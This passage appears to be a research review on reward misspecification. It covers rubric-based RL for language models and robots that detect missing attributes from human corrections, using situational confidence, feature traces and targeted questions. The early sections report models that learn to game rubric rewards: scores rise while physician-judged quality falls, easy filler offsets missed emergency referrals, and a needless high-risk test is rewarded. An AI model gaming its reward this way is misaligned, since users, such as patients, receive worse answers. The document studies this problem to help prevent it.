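*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* traces much of the failure to the way rubrics add up points. In its experiments, training another small model, Qwen3-4B, on medical rubrics raised the model's score on a standard medical benchmark from 26.6 to 32.1 but lowered its score on separate physician-written criteria from 54.1 to 26.0. When points are summed, an answer that misses an emergency referral can make up the lost points with easy advice, such as a reminder to drink water. Grouping the same criteria, unchanged, so that an answer had to meet every one in a group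 recovered a third of the loss. This part of the failure looks more like the result of an objective with the wrong curvature than of one with a missing attribute.

A test on the untrained model's answers more clearly separates attributes the reward underweights from those it omits. Deleting the key recommendation lowered the reward by 0.9 points, no more than a harmless paraphrase changed it. The reward covered that advice but gave it far too little weight. Adding a needless high-risk medical test raised the reward by 0.3 points because no criterion forbade it, which is a true omission. The proposed remedy groups the criteria and adds clauses for such failures. It raised the physicians' score to 36.8, still well below the untrained model's score.

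Results outside medicine were often better. Two judges without a rubric picked the untrained model's writing in at most 1.4 per cent of pairs. One judge picked its dialogue in 24 per cent of pairs and the other in 45 per cent. In science the judges disagreed almost completely. A rubric that leaves things out therefore doesn't always lower the quality of the whole answer.

Two other experiments found no general decline. In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026), a model learned to rewrite search queries, and its training reward rose with the scores outside judges gave the resulting answers. The rubric had to rank rewrites as experts did before it was used for training. *Autorubric* (2026) reports that after Qwen3-4B-Instruct trained on a rubric for following instructions, its performance held steady or improved on eight of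 nine types of instruction in a separate benchmark.

The second result is weak evidence about unscored qualities, because the benchmark measures much the same skill as the rubric. The training also lasted only 50 steps, and the damage can take longer to appear. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on medical rubrics and tested it on a different set of medical questions. The scores from a stronger judge peaked after about 240 steps and then declined, while the scores from the training judge kept rising. Randomly leaving out some criteria at each step reduced the decline, but this method can't reward a quality that no criterion names.

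### Adding criteria during training

Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, look for missing criteria while the model trains. One of their examples asks how to test for carbon dioxide, and the rubric gives 9 points for mentioning that limewater turns milky. An answer that adds an irrelevant fact about solubility gets full marks, and an answer that usefully adds that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide gets no more. Their method works as follows:

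1. The model in training and a comparison model, such as an earlier version of it, answer the same prompt.
2. A second language model compares eight pairs of answers and turns differences that the rubric doesn't cover into new criteria with weights.
3. It removes duplicates, which leaves about eight criteria, and these join the rubric before the next update.

Rezaei and colleagues justify this with a bound. If true reward is a weighted sum of yes-or-no criteria, the error in each training update is at most the total weight of the unlisted criteria times a factor that doesn't depend on the rubric. Adding a true criterion with the right weight lowers this maximum, but it may not lower the actual error.

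They trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct with several rewards and measured how often a judge preferred its answers to a reference model's:

| Training | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, corrected for length | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0% | 28.2% | 50.0% |
| Human-written rubrics | 46.4% | 28.0% | 52.4% |
| The same, plus a fixed list of general criteria | 44.4% | 30.3% | 53.8% |
| The same, plus criteria found during training | 55.0% | 30.4% | 56.5% |

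New criteria gave the best results on all three measures. However, correcting the AlpacaEval scores for length removes the whole gain from human-written rubrics and leaves the new criteria about two points ahead of the untrained model, level with the fixed list. Much of the apparent improvement on that benchmark may therefore reflect a preference for longer answers.

The method can find a missing quality only if the two answers differ in it. The second model is instructed to base every criterion on one of the answers and not on its own knowledge. If both answers ignore the patient's allergies, it will not write a criterion about allergies. Tien and colleagues' reward model had the same limit, and the remedy is again more varied examples.

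Even a criterion on the list may have no effect. Training of this kind reinforces answers that score above their group's average, so a criterion that every answer meets, or that none does, makes no difference. *RuACT* (2026) found this in 60.88 per cent of the pairs of criterion and prompt it examined. It gives the model guidance to help it meet criteria that no answer meets, and splits criteria that every answer meets into finer ones. *RARE* (2026) replaces criteria that every answer meets with newly found differences in quality. Replacement is risky because the old criterion would matter again if later answers stopped meeting it.

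Xia, Xu and Shi (2026), in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, treat giving an attribute low weight and leaving it out as separate problems. When they trained Qwen3-4B on chat rubrics, its conciseness scores fell even though the rubrics included criteria for conciseness. They then gave equal weight to each broad dimension of quality, such as factual reliability or communication style. This raised the average Arena-Hard score late in training from 67.4 to 72.5. The untrained model scored 61.8.

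Equal weights can't help with a dimension that a rubric lacks, and each prompt's rubric covered only two to five dimensions. To fill the gaps, Xia and colleagues take the score of a general reward model trained on comparisons, subtract the part that the rubric scores predict, and add the remainder to the rubric reward. They report better results than with either reward alone or their plain sum. But the remainder includes the reward model's errors as well as the qualities the rubric missed. If the model learned to favour long answers, for example, any part of this preference that the rubric scores don't predict becomes part of the new reward.

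## Detecting a missing attribute from human corrections

A learner may settle on a wrong hypothesis that predicts people's behaviour badly, because the others predict it even worse. But if every reward function a robot can represent predicts a person's choices so badly that they look careless, she may care about something that none of them includes.

A robot can detect a missing attribute using β, the parameter in the noisily rational model that measures how reliably people choose well. Most methods fix β at a value such as 1, but a robot can instead estimate it from each input and treat a low value as a sign that its hypotheses don't explain what the person is doing. Bobu and colleagues call this estimate situational confidence.

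### Predicting where people walk

The method grew out of research on pedestrians. *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) studies a small drone that has to cross a room where someone is walking. The drone assumes that she is heading straight for a goal. With a high β, it predicts that she will stay close to the direct route, and with a low β, it predicts that she could go in almost any direction. After each step she takes, it updates the probabilities of about ten values of β. Older steps count for less, so its confidence in its predictions can recover. It then chooses a route with an estimated collision risk of at most 1 per cent.

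Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them to three simulated drones. One inferred β, one kept it at 0.05 and one kept it at 10. When the walker went straight to a known goal, all three did about equally well. When she stepped around a coffee spill missing from the drones' models, the drone that inferred β generally kept further away from her than the other two and reached its destination sooner. When she walked to a goal that wasn't on the drones' list, all three kept a similar distance, but the drone that inferred β was several seconds faster.

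This drone doesn't need information about the spill, because keeping more distance is a sensible response to most surprises. A robot arm learning what someone wants has no such default. A low β suggests that the robot's hypotheses are inadequate, but it doesn't show what the person wants instead.

### Inferring the weights and β together

In their 2020 paper, Bobu and colleagues have the robot keep a probability for every combination of weights and β. The robot updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule with each demonstration or correction.

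The earlier example shows the difference. A woman who wants a cup kept away from her body corrects the robot from a low chair and then from a high stool. The robot still has only the hypotheses "likes high" and "likes low", but suppose it now starts with equal probability on β = 0 and β = 1. If β = 0, her pushes are random whatever she wants.

| Pushes up, down | "Likes high" if β is fixed at 1 | "Likes high" if the robot infers β | Probability that β = 0 |
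|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 2 (chair only) | 99.8% | 87% | 25% |
| 10, 10 | 50% | 50% | 92% |
| 12, 18 | 0.2% | 39% | 78% |

With β fixed, the robot ends up almost certain of "likes low". When it infers β, it concludes that neither hypothesis explains her pushes well and stays unsure about height, but only after she moves to the stool. While she sits in the chair, height is a good proxy for distance, so "likes high" explains her pushes and the robot has little evidence that an attribute is missing.

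Larger weights have the same effect on the predictions as a larger β, so estimates of β are comparable only if the weights have a fixed size. Otherwise, a β of 1 could mean either that a hypothesis explains the input well or that it barely explains it. Bobu and colleagues therefore require the squares of the weights to add up to 1. For their three features (efficiency, table distance and laptop intrusion), they compare 171 combinations, pairing each of 19 sets of weights with each of nine values of β between 0.01 and 100.

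The robot flags a possible missing attribute if the most probable β is below a threshold for every set of weights. A low β for one set of weights is not enough, since someone who cares only about the table will look careless under the hypothesis that she cares only about the laptop. The threshold has no natural value, so Bobu and colleagues suggest choosing it using a few simulated demonstrations.

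To work out how likely a demonstration is, the robot also has to compare it with all the other paths the person could have taken. There are infinitely many, so Bobu and colleagues use a sample of 1,500, each optimized for a random set of weights. They say this works well in practice but has no theoretical justification.

### Four sets of demonstrations

Bobu and colleagues tested this version with 12 people and a robot arm with seven joints. The participants first practised moving the arm by hand. They then guided it from a cupboard shelf, across a laptop, to a point just above a table, while it held a cup of coffee. The robot always had the same three features, but the instructions and the person's position varied:

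| Instruction | Does the robot have the feature? | Result from one demonstration | Result from all 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the cup away from the laptop | Yes | Right weights and high β in 10 of 12 cases | Right weights, β about 1 |
| Keep the cup away from your body | No | Low β for all weights | Even more probability on the lowest β |
| The same, from a different position | No | High β for avoiding the laptop in some cases, low β for all weights in others | Fairly low β, with laptop avoidance slightly ahead |
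| Keep the cup close to the table | Yes | No clear winner among the weights | Right weights, fairly high β |

The first two cases went as hoped. In the laptop case, the best single demonstration gave a β of about 100. Two participants brought the cup too close to the laptop, which lowered the estimate for the whole group, but the robot still found the right weights.

In the third case, the robot failed to detect an omission. From the new position, some of the paths that kept the cup away from participants' bodies also kept it away from the laptop, so the robot inferred with high confidence that the participants who took them cared about the laptop. Other participants took a short path that avoided their bodies but ignored the laptop, and their demonstrations gave a low β.

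In the fourth case, the robot had the relevant feature but struggled to recognize it. The feature adds up the cup's distance to the table over the whole path, so the best path lowers the cup immediately and then moves it along just above the surface. Most participants lowered the cup gradually. Bobu and colleagues consider the feature hard to demonstrate and show that more demonstrations solve the problem. But the robot's low confidence was arguably justified, because the feature doesn't match what people mean by keeping a cup close to a table. Combining the demonstrations correctly identified the relevant feature but hid this mismatch.

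These results show that β can behave as intended. They don't show how often it will, because Bobu and colleagues judged the results by inspecting the probabilities for each case and did not measure how often a threshold would fail to detect an omission or raise a false alarm.

### Judging a single push

A correction needs a faster method, because the person expects the arm to respond while she is pushing it. Updating every combination of weights and β would take too long if the weights can take any value. Bobu and colleagues therefore assume that she first decides what features the new path should have and then chooses a push that produces them. This lets the robot estimate β before it considers the weights:

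1. The robot records the push, u, as seven torques, one for each joint. The sum of their squares, |u|², measures the person's effort.
2. It bends its planned path in the direction of the push, spreading the change smoothly along the path, and computes the features of the bent path.
3. It searches for u\*, the smallest push that would have produced the same features.
4. It estimates β from the effort she could have saved.
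5. It converts β into a probability that its features explain the push.
6. It updates its weights, by less if this probability is low, and plans a new path.

If the robot's hypotheses include only the cup's distance to the table, for example, the easiest way for a person to bring the cup closer to the table is to push it straight down. A mostly sideways push that lowers the cup by the same amount takes far more effort than necessary, which suggests the person wanted something else.

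The formula for β in the fourth step is

β = k ÷ (2λ(|u|² − |u\*|²))

where k is the number of torques and λ is the weight the model gives to effort. It follows from the noisily rational model. Among pushes that produce the same features, only effort makes one better than another, so the probability of a push is proportional to exp(−βλ|u|²). Dividing by the total for all such pushes, which Bobu and colleagues approximate with a bell curve around u\*, gives a probability proportional to

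β^(k/2) × exp(−βλ(|u|² − |u\*|²))

As β rises, the first factor grows and the second shrinks. Their product is highest where k ÷ 2β equals λ(|u|² − |u\*|²), and solving for β gives the formula.

Suppose k = 7, λ = 1 and |u|² = 10. If the smallest push with the same effect has |u\*|² = 9, then β is 7 ÷ 2, or 3.5. If it has |u\*|² = 3, β is 7 ÷ 14, or 0.5. When a single feature changes in proportion to the push, the person's push is 18 degrees away from the most efficient direction in the first case and 57 degrees away in the second.

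The formula also makes harder pushes look less reasonable. If the person pushes twice as hard in the same direction as in the first example, |u|² is 40, |u\*|² is 36 and β falls from 3.5 to 0.875, even though she may want the same thing and only feel more strongly about it.

To interpret β, the robot needs typical values to compare it with. Bobu and colleagues collected corrections from people whose aims they knew, computed β for each, and fitted one curve to the values for corrections the robot's features could explain and another to the rest. Suppose a β of 0.5 is three times as common among unexplained corrections as among explained ones. If the robot starts with equal odds, it then assigns a 25 per cent probability to its features explaining the correction. Because the robot compares β values only with each other, the choice of λ makes no difference as long as it stays the same throughout.

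The robot then makes only part of the usual weight update:

share of the update = P₁L₁ ÷ (P₁L₁ + P₀L₀)

P₁ is the probability that the features explain the push and P₀ is the probability that they don't. L₁ and L₀ measure how likely the observed change in the features is in each case. If L₁ and L₀ are equal, the share is P₁. In the example, a push that would normally raise the penalty on table distance by 0.2 would then raise it by 0.05. The fixed-β method is the special case where P₁ is always 1, so the robot learns in full from every push.

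L₀ comes from a bell curve centred on the features of the robot's current plan, since a push meant to correct something else should change the known features only by accident. If this curve is extremely wide or extremely narrow, L₀ drops almost to zero and the robot goes back to learning fully from every push. L₀ can also be this small when a push happens to change a known feature by a very large amount, which can lead to a nearly full update even when β is low.

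### Corrections on a real arm

Bobu and colleagues first tested the estimate of β on the recorded pushes described earlier, in which 12 people corrected the cup's tilt or position. They removed different features from the robot's model and computed the β it would have estimated for each push. The estimates were significantly higher when the model included the feature the person was correcting (F(1, 521) = 9.91, p = 0.0017). Estimates made without that feature were close to zero and varied much less.

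A difference in average β doesn't show that β can reliably detect a missing feature from a single push. A standard conversion of the F value implies that the presence of the feature accounts for only about 2 per cent of the variation in β. This figure may understate how well β separates the two groups, because β becomes very large when a push is almost perfectly efficient, and a few such values can dominate the variation. An error rate for single pushes would measure β's reliability directly, but the study reports only the comparison of averages.

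Another 12 people then took part in a study where the arm learned as they pushed it. None of them had used this robot before, and ten had technical backgrounds. In two tasks the robot carried a cup too high above the table, and in the other two it held the cup at the wrong angle. For each fault, the robot had the relevant feature in one task and lacked it in the other. Each participant did all four tasks with both learning methods, in random order and without knowing how either worked.

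To give all participants the same aim, Bobu and colleagues showed them the faulty path and then the path they should teach. When the robot lacked the feature, participants also had to correct any unwanted side effects. The main measure was regret, the difference between the features of the robot's path and those of the ideal path. A second measure was the total distance the weights moved during learning, since a large total suggests that the robot kept revising what it had learned.

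| Measure | Robot lacks the feature | Robot has the feature |
|---|---|---|
| Regret | Lower with estimated β (p = 0.001) | No significant difference (p = 0.9991) |
| Distance the weights moved | Shorter with estimated β (p = 0.0025) | No significant difference (p = 0.1584) |

The paper illustrates how the fixed-β method goes wrong. The robot's hypotheses include only distance to the table, and a person repeatedly pushes the cup upright. Each push also changes the cup's height a little, so the robot changes its weight on table distance, and the arm begins to oscillate. With estimated β, the robot almost ignores these pushes and its path stays smooth. When the person does want the cup nearer the table, both methods learn the right weight.

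Participants also reported less unintended learning with estimated β. The reported p-value of 0.0046 doesn't match the test statistic and degrees of freedom beside it, which give about 0.02, but both are below the usual 0.05 threshold. Participants' ratings of whether the robot completed the task as they wanted (p = 0.348) and whether it understood what they wanted (p = 0.46) did not differ significantly.

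This is good evidence that the method protects weights that were already right and does little or no harm when the hypothesis space is adequate. It is weaker evidence that the method would detect an attribute nobody has thought of. The study used the curves fitted to the earlier recordings of the same arm and the same kinds of correction, and the researchers had to remove features they already knew about to get examples of unexplained corrections. The 2018 paper by Bobu and colleagues adds no evidence on this point because it reports the same two experiments on corrections, with identical statistics.

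### Clumsiness or a missing attribute

A low β can also mean that the person is bad at moving the arm. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish a missing attribute from a wrong model of how people choose.

Elsewhere, β measures this kind of unreliability. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) describes a study in which seven people taught a learner to move around a grid. They gave demonstrations with slippery controls and chose between pairs of paths, which was easier. The learner estimated each β from four reward functions and used it to infer a fifth. For demonstrations, this worked better than assuming β = 1, but it mattered less for comparisons because people chose almost perfectly. Differences in β in this study reflected the difficulty of the controls, not gaps in the hypotheses.

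A robot could combine the two readings by measuring someone's usual β on tasks where its features are adequate and raising a flag only when β falls well below that level. The fitted curves already do this for an average person, since the explained corrections include clumsy ones. But people's habits may also depend on the robot. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) sets out to test whether people wait longer before they correct a robot that seems competent. If they do, and then push harder to make up for the delay, the formula will give a lower β even though no attribute is missing.

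A single β also doesn't show which part of a demonstration was careless. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) gives each feature its own β. In the paper's example, a person carries a coffee cup across a table and concentrates on keeping it upright, so its distance from a laptop varies from one demonstration to the next. She may not care about the laptop, or she may have been too busy to attend to it. The demonstrations are the same either way, so analyzing them further can't show which explanation is right.

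Their robot looks for features that vary more than they should. It first simulates many paths that optimize a given feature and many that ignore it, to learn how much the feature varies in each case. It then works out which set of features the person most probably neglected and asks about them, with a message such as "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop". The person gives new demonstrations with that in mind, and the robot relies on these for the neglected features. In simulation and in a study with a real arm, the robot recovered people's rewards better with these targeted questions than with random questions or just more data.

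Asking the person handles clumsy corrections better than any threshold for β. But Merker and colleagues assume that the robot already has a list of candidate features, and they use a language model to judge which are relevant. Their method therefore finds underspecified features, which are those on the list whose weights the demonstrations don't settle. If the list doesn't include distance from the person's body, the robot can't ask about it.

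### Corrections that fit by accident

The robot can also make the opposite error and find a good explanation for a correction that was about something else. Bobu and colleagues consider this perhaps the biggest limitation of their work, and the risk grows with the number of features. A push consists of seven torques. If the robot had to match seven independent features at once, usually no smaller push nearby would produce them all. The actual push would then be the smallest one, and β would be infinite whatever the person meant.

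The real-time method avoids this extreme by estimating β for each feature separately. Bobu and colleagues chose this approach because people often change several features by accident. But adding features still makes chance matches more common. A push in a random direction has about a 5 per cent chance of having at least half its squared size in the direction that changes a given feature. With 20 unrelated features, the chance that at least one matches this well is about 64 per cent.

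More corrections would expose most of these coincidences but, as with the woman who never leaves her chair, not a lasting correlation. Bobu and colleagues therefore call for both more input and diverse input, and say researchers still need to work out how a robot should ask for it.

Sometimes the user has no reason to correct the robot, so a method that looks for badly explained corrections has no corrections to examine. In an example from *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), a robot has learned to keep coffee away from a laptop but has no feature for phones. When a phone is also present, the robot appears to avoid both, so the user sees nothing to correct. The gap becomes visible only when the phone is there without the laptop and the user has to tell the robot not to spill on it.

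### What to do with an unexplained correction

Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot handling an object together with a person could stop and ask what she meant, while a robot doing a task by itself near people could dismiss the correction and carry on. Their real-time method is close to the second option, because it shrinks the update towards zero as β falls.

Dismissing a correction keeps the robot from learning something false, but the person still doesn't get what she wanted. In the study, a robot without a feature for tilt could keep its weight on table distance unchanged, but it couldn't learn to hold the cup upright. This may be why participants reported less unintended learning but no improvement in how well the robot did the task. A tilted cup matters little, but if the missing attribute were someone's safety, the dismissed push might be the robot's only warning. Stopping to ask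 therefore seems the better default whenever a mistake could injure someone.

The robot also loses information when it dismisses corrections. Ten pushes in the same direction are strong evidence that something is missing, even if each looks like noise alone, but the real-time method evaluates each push separately. Li, Canberk and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections*, point out that people often need several corrections to convey what they want. In their experiments, users conveyed their aims best when the robot interpreted their corrections as a sequence. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (2026) proposes using when and where people intervene as further evidence about their goals. Neither method is designed to detect omissions, but both use information that could help. For instance, if a person always pushes just as the cup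 passes her face, the timing is a strong hint about what the robot has missed.

A third response is to hand over control. Zurek, Bobu and colleagues (2021), in *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy*, apply situational confidence to a robot arm that a person steers with a keyboard. The arm guesses which of its known tasks she has in mind and adds its own movements to help. For each task, it estimates

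β = tk ÷ (2 × excess cost)

where t is the number of time steps so far and k is the number of components in each movement command. The excess cost is how much worse her path is for that task than the best possible path, assuming that she finishes as efficiently as she can from where she is now. Dividing by time matters because even a good operator's small errors add up.

The person's share of control is 1 ÷ β, or all of it if β is below 1. Suppose 20 time steps have passed and k is 7. If the excess cost for the likeliest task is 10, β is 7 and her commands get a weight of one seventh. If the excess cost is 200, β is 0.35 and she has full control. Doubling every cost would halve β, so designers have to choose the scale of the costs carefully. If β is below a threshold for every task, the robot treats the task as unknown and can ask for demonstrations, from which it learns a new cost function.

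Zurek and colleagues also show why the robot shouldn't rely on the probability it assigns to each known task. They steered a simulated arm towards a goal it didn't know. Neither of its two known goals explained the movement well, but one explained it better than the other, so the probability of that goal quickly rose to nearly 100 per cent. A robot that shared control according to this probability would have taken over completely and moved to the wrong place. Their method instead used estimates of β, which stayed low for both goals, so the person kept full control. In a user study, the method significantly outperformed earlier ones on tasks the robot didn't know, and still performed well on those it did.

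Handing control to the person works better than dismissing her correction because she can then do what she wanted. But she has to do all the work, and the approach assumes she is already steering. A robot that carries cups by itself would have to stop and wait for someone to take hold of it.

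## Finding out what the missing attribute is

A robot that stops because it can't explain a correction has to find out what the person wanted. It could ask her to demonstrate the whole task again, but many rewards would fit what she shows it. If she carries a cup around a laptop, she may be protecting the laptop, or she may like curved paths. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (2020), Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues have the robot ask her only about the missing feature.

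### Teaching one feature by hand

When the robot's estimate of β for a correction falls below a threshold, the robot asks for feature traces, which are short movements that take one feature from high to low. To teach closeness to a laptop, the person holds the cup directly over the laptop and moves it away until she is comfortable with the distance. She repeats this from different heights and in different directions. She only has to keep moving away, rather than rate positions on a scale, which people do unreliably.

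A small neural network learns the feature from these traces. Its inputs are the positions of the robot's joints and of the objects in the room, and it gives each state s a score, φ(s). The robot treats the order of states within a trace as a set of noisily rational judgements:

P(a, b) = exp(φ(a)) ÷ (exp(φ(a)) + exp(φ(b)))

P(a, b) is the probability that state a ranks above state b. Training uses two kinds of pairs:

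- In an ordered pair, both states come from the same trace and a comes before b, so a should have the higher score.
- In a tie, the two states are the starting points of different traces, or their end points, and should have equal scores.

The training loss adds them up:

loss = sum over ordered pairs of −log P(a, b) + sum over ties of −½ log(P(a, b) × P(b, a))

An ordered pair, in which a should score higher than b, adds 0.31 to the loss if the network scores a one unit above b, 0.69 if it scores them equally, and 1.31 if it scores a one unit below b. A tied pair adds the least when the network scores both equally, and that minimum is 0.69. Without ties, the network's scores could fall from 10 to 9 along one trace and from 2 to 1 along another, even though both traces start with the cup over the laptop.

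A few traces provide a lot of data. A trace of 30 states contains 435 ordered pairs, so ten such traces contain 4,350, but only 90 ties. To keep the ordered pairs from outweighing the ties, Bobu and colleagues include each tie five times and give each copy ten times the weight. In this example, the two kinds of pairs then count about equally.

The robot adds the finished feature to its list with a weight of zero. It then uses the earlier push it couldn't explain to update that weight.

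Traces also cover situations that demonstrations leave out. People who want to protect a laptop don't hold coffee over the keyboard when they demonstrate the task, so their demonstrations contain little information about how bad that would be. The traces for this feature start with the coffee over the keyboard. The feeding robot studied by Tien and colleagues failed because its training data had a similar gap, with few movements going behind the patient's head.

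### How good the learned features are

Bobu and colleagues tested six features on a real robot arm with seven joints. One was the distance between the cup and a person's body, the attribute missing from the kitchen example. They measured it horizontally and gave the person three times as much room in front as at the sides. An expert who knew the algorithm recorded 20 traces for most features and 40 for the two hardest. The researchers then compared the learned scores with the true feature at 10,000 positions within the arm's reach, many of them far from any trace.

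In a longer account of the same work, *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022) report that four traces were enough to learn distance to the table and distance to the laptop, but other features needed more. The hardest one penalized moving over either of two objects and, less strongly, moving between them. The network learned only its general shape from ten traces.

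The network can build a feature only from its inputs. If these don't include the position of a cat, a person who guides the arm away from the cat will at best teach it to avoid that part of the room, even after the cat has left. The traces also have to vary in the right ways. The expert recorded traces with the laptop in several places so that the laptop feature would still work after someone moved the laptop.

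Too many inputs can also mislead the network. When it received both the positions and the orientation of the robot's hand, it learned coincidental patterns between them, so Bobu and colleagues trained each feature on positions alone or on orientation alone. An automatic procedure chose correctly between the two in about 85 per cent of experiments. With this method, designers don't have to write every feature in advance, but they still have to decide what the robot should measure.

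### Compared with learning the whole reward

The main alternative is to train a neural network to learn the whole reward from demonstrations. Bobu and colleagues compared the two approaches in three tasks. In each, the robot had one relevant feature and one irrelevant feature but lacked a second relevant one. The reward network could also use the known features, and it learned from expert demonstrations chosen to be informative. Each method received up to ten recordings, but the reward network had more data because demonstrations are longer than traces.

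Feature traces led to a more accurate reward at every amount of data. Their error also fell steadily as the number of traces grew, while the reward network's error showed no such trend. The robot's paths improved too, but by less. A standard conversion of the test statistics implies that, after allowing for the task and the amount of data, the choice of method explains about 36 per cent of the remaining variation in reward accuracy but only about 2 per cent in path quality. A reward can be wrong about many positions without affecting a particular path, although those errors may matter when the robot goes somewhere new.

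Twelve people who didn't know the method then taught three features in a simulator, because the pandemic ruled out using the real arm. They practised on another feature first and gave ten traces for each of the three. Their features were much closer to the expert's than to an untrained network's. The difference between users and the expert was not statistically significant (p = 0.0964), but with only 12 people, this is weak evidence that users teach as well as an expert. Participants who taught better than average were more certain that the robot had learned the right feature, even before they saw the result.

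The 2022 paper adds a harder test, in which the robot starts with no features and people teach every one of them:

| What the robot lacked | Who taught the features | Reward accuracy compared with the reward network |
|---|---|---|
| One feature | Expert, real arm | Better |
| One feature | New users, simulator | Better |
| All features | Expert, real arm | Better |
| All features | New users, simulator | No reliable difference |

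The last result suggests that the method works best for adding one missing feature to an otherwise good list, since the errors in several roughly taught features can accumulate. Bobu and colleagues advise caution about this result, because the reward network had expert demonstrations from the real arm, while the users had to drag a simulated one with a mouse. But users had the same handicap when only one feature was missing, and their features still led to a better reward.

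The user study also left out the hardest part, which is identifying the missing feature. The researchers told participants which feature to teach and showed them how to give traces. They assume that someone who has just corrected a robot knows what she was correcting, which is reasonable when the problem is a cup near her face. But if a movement just felt wrong, she may find it hard to say what bothered her. Bobu and colleagues also expect difficulty with abstract features such as comfort, and with strict limits, where the feature changes abruptly from acceptable to unacceptable rather than gradually.

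### Finding features that demonstrations neglect

Sometimes the robot already has the right feature, but the demonstrations don't settle how much it matters. *Robots That Know What to Ask* looks for such underspecified features by measuring how much each one varies across the demonstrations. It then asks the person for new demonstrations that focus on them, and relies on those to learn their weights. Each feature has its own β for how carefully she attended to it, so the probability of a path is proportional to

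exp(β₁ × weight₁ × feature₁ + β₂ × weight₂ × feature₂ + …)

If β is zero for distance from the laptop, every weight on that feature predicts the same demonstrations. To find the neglected features, the robot calculates, for each subset of the features, the probability that the person neglected exactly that subset.

Suppose there are two features, distance from the laptop and distance from the table. The laptop distance varies a lot, which is five times as likely if the person neglected the laptop. The table distance varies little, which is ten times as likely if she attended to the table. If every combination of neglected features is equally probable at first, the relative probabilities become 5 that she neglected the laptop alone, 1 that she neglected neither, 0.5 that she neglected both and 0.1 that she neglected the table alone. The robot is then 76 per cent sure that she neglected only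 the laptop, and asks about that.

The number of feature subsets doubles with each added feature, from 16 with four features to 256 with eight. Merker and colleagues therefore have a language model, GPT-5.2, remove features that seem irrelevant to the task before the robot looks for neglected ones.

In simulation, a robot received ten demonstrations that neglected one or two of four relevant features, and then up to five more on the features it asked about. It generally recovered the reward faster than robots that asked about features at random, and came close to one that knew which features the demonstrator had neglected. The approach also worked with four irrelevant objects on the table. When the neglected feature was distance to the table, there was less room for improvement, because paths that did well on the other three features often stayed near the table anyway.

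In the user study, 12 people taught a real arm to carry a mug. All of them knew the four objectives in advance. The robot either asked for demonstrations without guidance, first showed the path it would take, or named the feature it was uncertain about. Merker and colleagues added each person's demonstrations to the same initial set and measured how the learned reward changed:

| What the robot did | Did learning treat the new demonstrations as being about one feature? | Change in reward |
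|---|---|---|
| Asked without guidance | No | −0.018 |
| Showed its path | No | −0.016 |
| Named the feature | Yes | +0.021 |
| Named the feature | No | −0.017 |

Naming the feature was the only request that improved the reward, but the last row shows that it helped only if the learning algorithm also used the name. When Merker and colleagues processed the demonstrations from all three requests in the same way, the differences between the requests were no longer significant. So most of the benefit seems to come from using the name to interpret the new demonstrations, not from people giving better ones. Naming the feature is still worthwhile, since the robot would otherwise have to guess what people had focused on. Participants did not find this request less work. Five preferred to see the robot's path, five preferred to hear the feature's name, and two preferred no guidance.

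The robot in this study always named the right feature, so the study tested the request but not the robot's ability to find neglected features. The wording also caused confusion because it directed people's attention to a feature without specifying what they should show. When the robot was uncertain about distance to the laptop, some participants demonstrated a safe working distance and others stayed as far away as they could. Their distances varied more than twice as much as in demonstrations given without guidance.

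### Asking the person to choose between paths

More demonstrations put the work back on someone who has already struggled to show what she wants. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, have the robot show her two paths and ask which she prefers. The robot first edits its beliefs about the weights, using the same diagnosis of the demonstrations:

- For features she attended to, it keeps what it learned.
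- For features she neglected, it discards its estimate and treats all weights within the allowed range as equally plausible.
- For features that a language model considers irrelevant, it expects weights near zero.

It then picks the pair of paths for which the answer should reduce its uncertainty the most. Suppose a robot gives equal probability to a weight of 0 and a weight of 4 on distance from her body. Two paths differ only in that one passes a unit further from her. If the weight is 0, she picks each path half of the time, and if it is 4, she picks the distant path 98 per cent of the time. Her answer gives the robot 0.26 bits of information on average, where one bit is the information in a fair coin toss. If the robot already knew the weight, her answer would give it no information. Discarding the misleading estimates thus steers the questions towards the neglected features without further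 instruction.

The comparison method, standard active preference learning, also picks informative questions but keeps everything it inferred from the demonstrations. Across 20 simulated combinations of task and neglected features, the edited beliefs led to rewards 13.0 per cent better after five questions and 11.3 per cent better after ten. The largest gap, 30.8 per cent after four questions, came when the robot carried a sharp utensil and the demonstrations had neglected both its distance from a person and whether it pointed at her.

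If the robot wrongly infers that the person neglected a feature she demonstrated well, it discards good evidence and performs worse until her answers replace that evidence.

The robot can also tell her which feature to focus on when she compares the paths. In the simulations, this helped at first, but performance later declined when the demonstrations had neglected only one feature. Her answers then concerned only that feature, so its estimated weight kept growing relative to the others, and the robot learned nothing about how she weighs the features against each other. Merker and colleagues suggest widening the instruction to more features as the robot becomes more certain, but leave this to future work.

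A study with 12 people tested both parts of the method. Each person answered ten questions per task about simulated paths, with and without the edited beliefs, and with and without an explanation of what to focus on. The edited beliefs and the explanation each improved the final reward (p < 0.001 for both), and combining them helped more than the sum of their separate effects. Explanations also lowered the reported workload from about 25 to about 17 on a 100-point scale. But the initial demonstrations came from a simulated person, and the researchers gave the robot the correct diagnosis. The researchers also set the four objectives that participants used to answer the questions, so the study doesn't show how well the questions uncover what people themselves want.

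The answers took far less physical effort than demonstrations. Participants in the two explanation conditions rated the physical demand at 3.8 out of 100, compared with 31.7 for the people who had guided the arm in the earlier study. Their overall workload was also lower, at 17.4 against 24.2, but that difference was not significant. The comparison is rough because the two experiments had different participants, but clicking on a path is very likely easier than moving an arm.

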